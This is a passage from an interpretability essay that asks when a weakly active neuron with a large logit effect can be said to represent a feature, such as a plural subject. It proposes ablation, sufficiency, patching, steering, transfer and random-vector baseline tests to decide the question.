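Supporters of single-neuron explanations can say that a weakly active neuron with a large effect is performing its usual function at a low level, or that it has a second function at low activations. Either could be right, but the neuron's usual label is not evidence for a second function.

In a distributed explanation, the small activation may be the neuron's share of a direction across many neurons. This explains why the activation is small, but it makes the large effect harder to explain. If 400 neurons had equal shares and their effects added up, an effect of 1 logit from one neuron would imply a total effect of 400 logits, which is far larger than logit differences usually are.

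A distributed explanation of a neuron with low activation and a large effect must also account for the size of that effect. The neurons may contribute very unequal shares, or other neurons may cancel most of the total. The weak neuron may push a later unit over a threshold, or multiply a strong signal from elsewhere. In these last two cases, the explanation should name the later unit or the other signal as well as the weak neuron. An effect of 0.01 logits would be much easier to reconcile with equal shares, because 400 such effects add up to 4 logits.

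### Tests for choosing

Suppose a researcher claims that a neuron with an activation of 0.2 after "The parents" signals a plural subject, and that this is why the model writes "are".

She should first test necessity with several replacement values, on prompts where "are" leads by a wide margin, because a small effect can look decisive in a near-tie. Even a clear result may show only that the ablation disrupted something else. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts their singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. She can check for something similar in a network by training it briefly after the ablation. If performance returns quickly, the rest of the network can do without the neuron, although the original network may still have been using it.

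To test sufficiency, she could ablate everything except the neuron and calculate its faithfulness. Almost any single neuron would fail this test, because the model also needs other neurons to process the sentence. Comparing sets of different sizes is fairer. If the neuron alone has a faithfulness of 0.05, the best 20 neurons have 0.4 and the best 200 have 0.95, the explanation should be about the 200. If the neuron and two others have 0.9, she can reasonably name those three. Another useful test is to copy the neuron's activation from "The parents" into "The parent". If the claim is right, the model should then move towards "are".

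Arora and colleagues steer by multiplying activations by a factor, which changes low activations very little. Multiplying 0.2 by 4 gives only 0.8, and an activation of exactly 0 doesn't change at all. Adding a fixed amount avoids this problem, but a large addition may not show what the neuron does at low activation. If the neuron's activation is usually about 3, raising it from 0.2 to 3 tests what it does when strongly active, which may differ from what it does at 0.2. Small changes around 0.2 are better evidence about the weak activation.

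A claim about a feature should also transfer to new inputs. The neuron should shift the output from "has" towards "have" and from "does" towards "do" after other plural subjects, and should not respond to whether a distracting noun is singular or plural. She could repeat the test in a copy of the model trained from different random weights. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that features from separately trained sparse autoencoders can differ even when they occupy much the same subspaces. If the same were true of neurons, a subspace explanation would carry over to the new model, but a single-neuron explanation would not.

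Finally, she should compare the neuron with random vectors that have the same effect on the original prompt. She would add a random vector to the residual stream just after the neuron's layer and adjust its length until it changed the logit difference as much as ablating the neuron did. With 4,096 dimensions, the slope along a random direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64, of the slope along the steepest one, so the random vectors will usually have to be much longer than the neuron's contribution if the neuron's output weights point in a sensitive direction.

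She would then apply the same random vectors to the new prompts. Some of these vectors will probably also move "has" towards "have", because the model may use similar directions for both verbs, so a little transfer doesn't show that the neuron represents number. The claim becomes convincing if the neuron changes the right verbs much more consistently than the random vectors do and doesn't change unrelated answers, such as the names of capital cities. If the random vectors do just as well, she has found a sensitive point in the model but has no reason to say that the neuron represents a plural subject.
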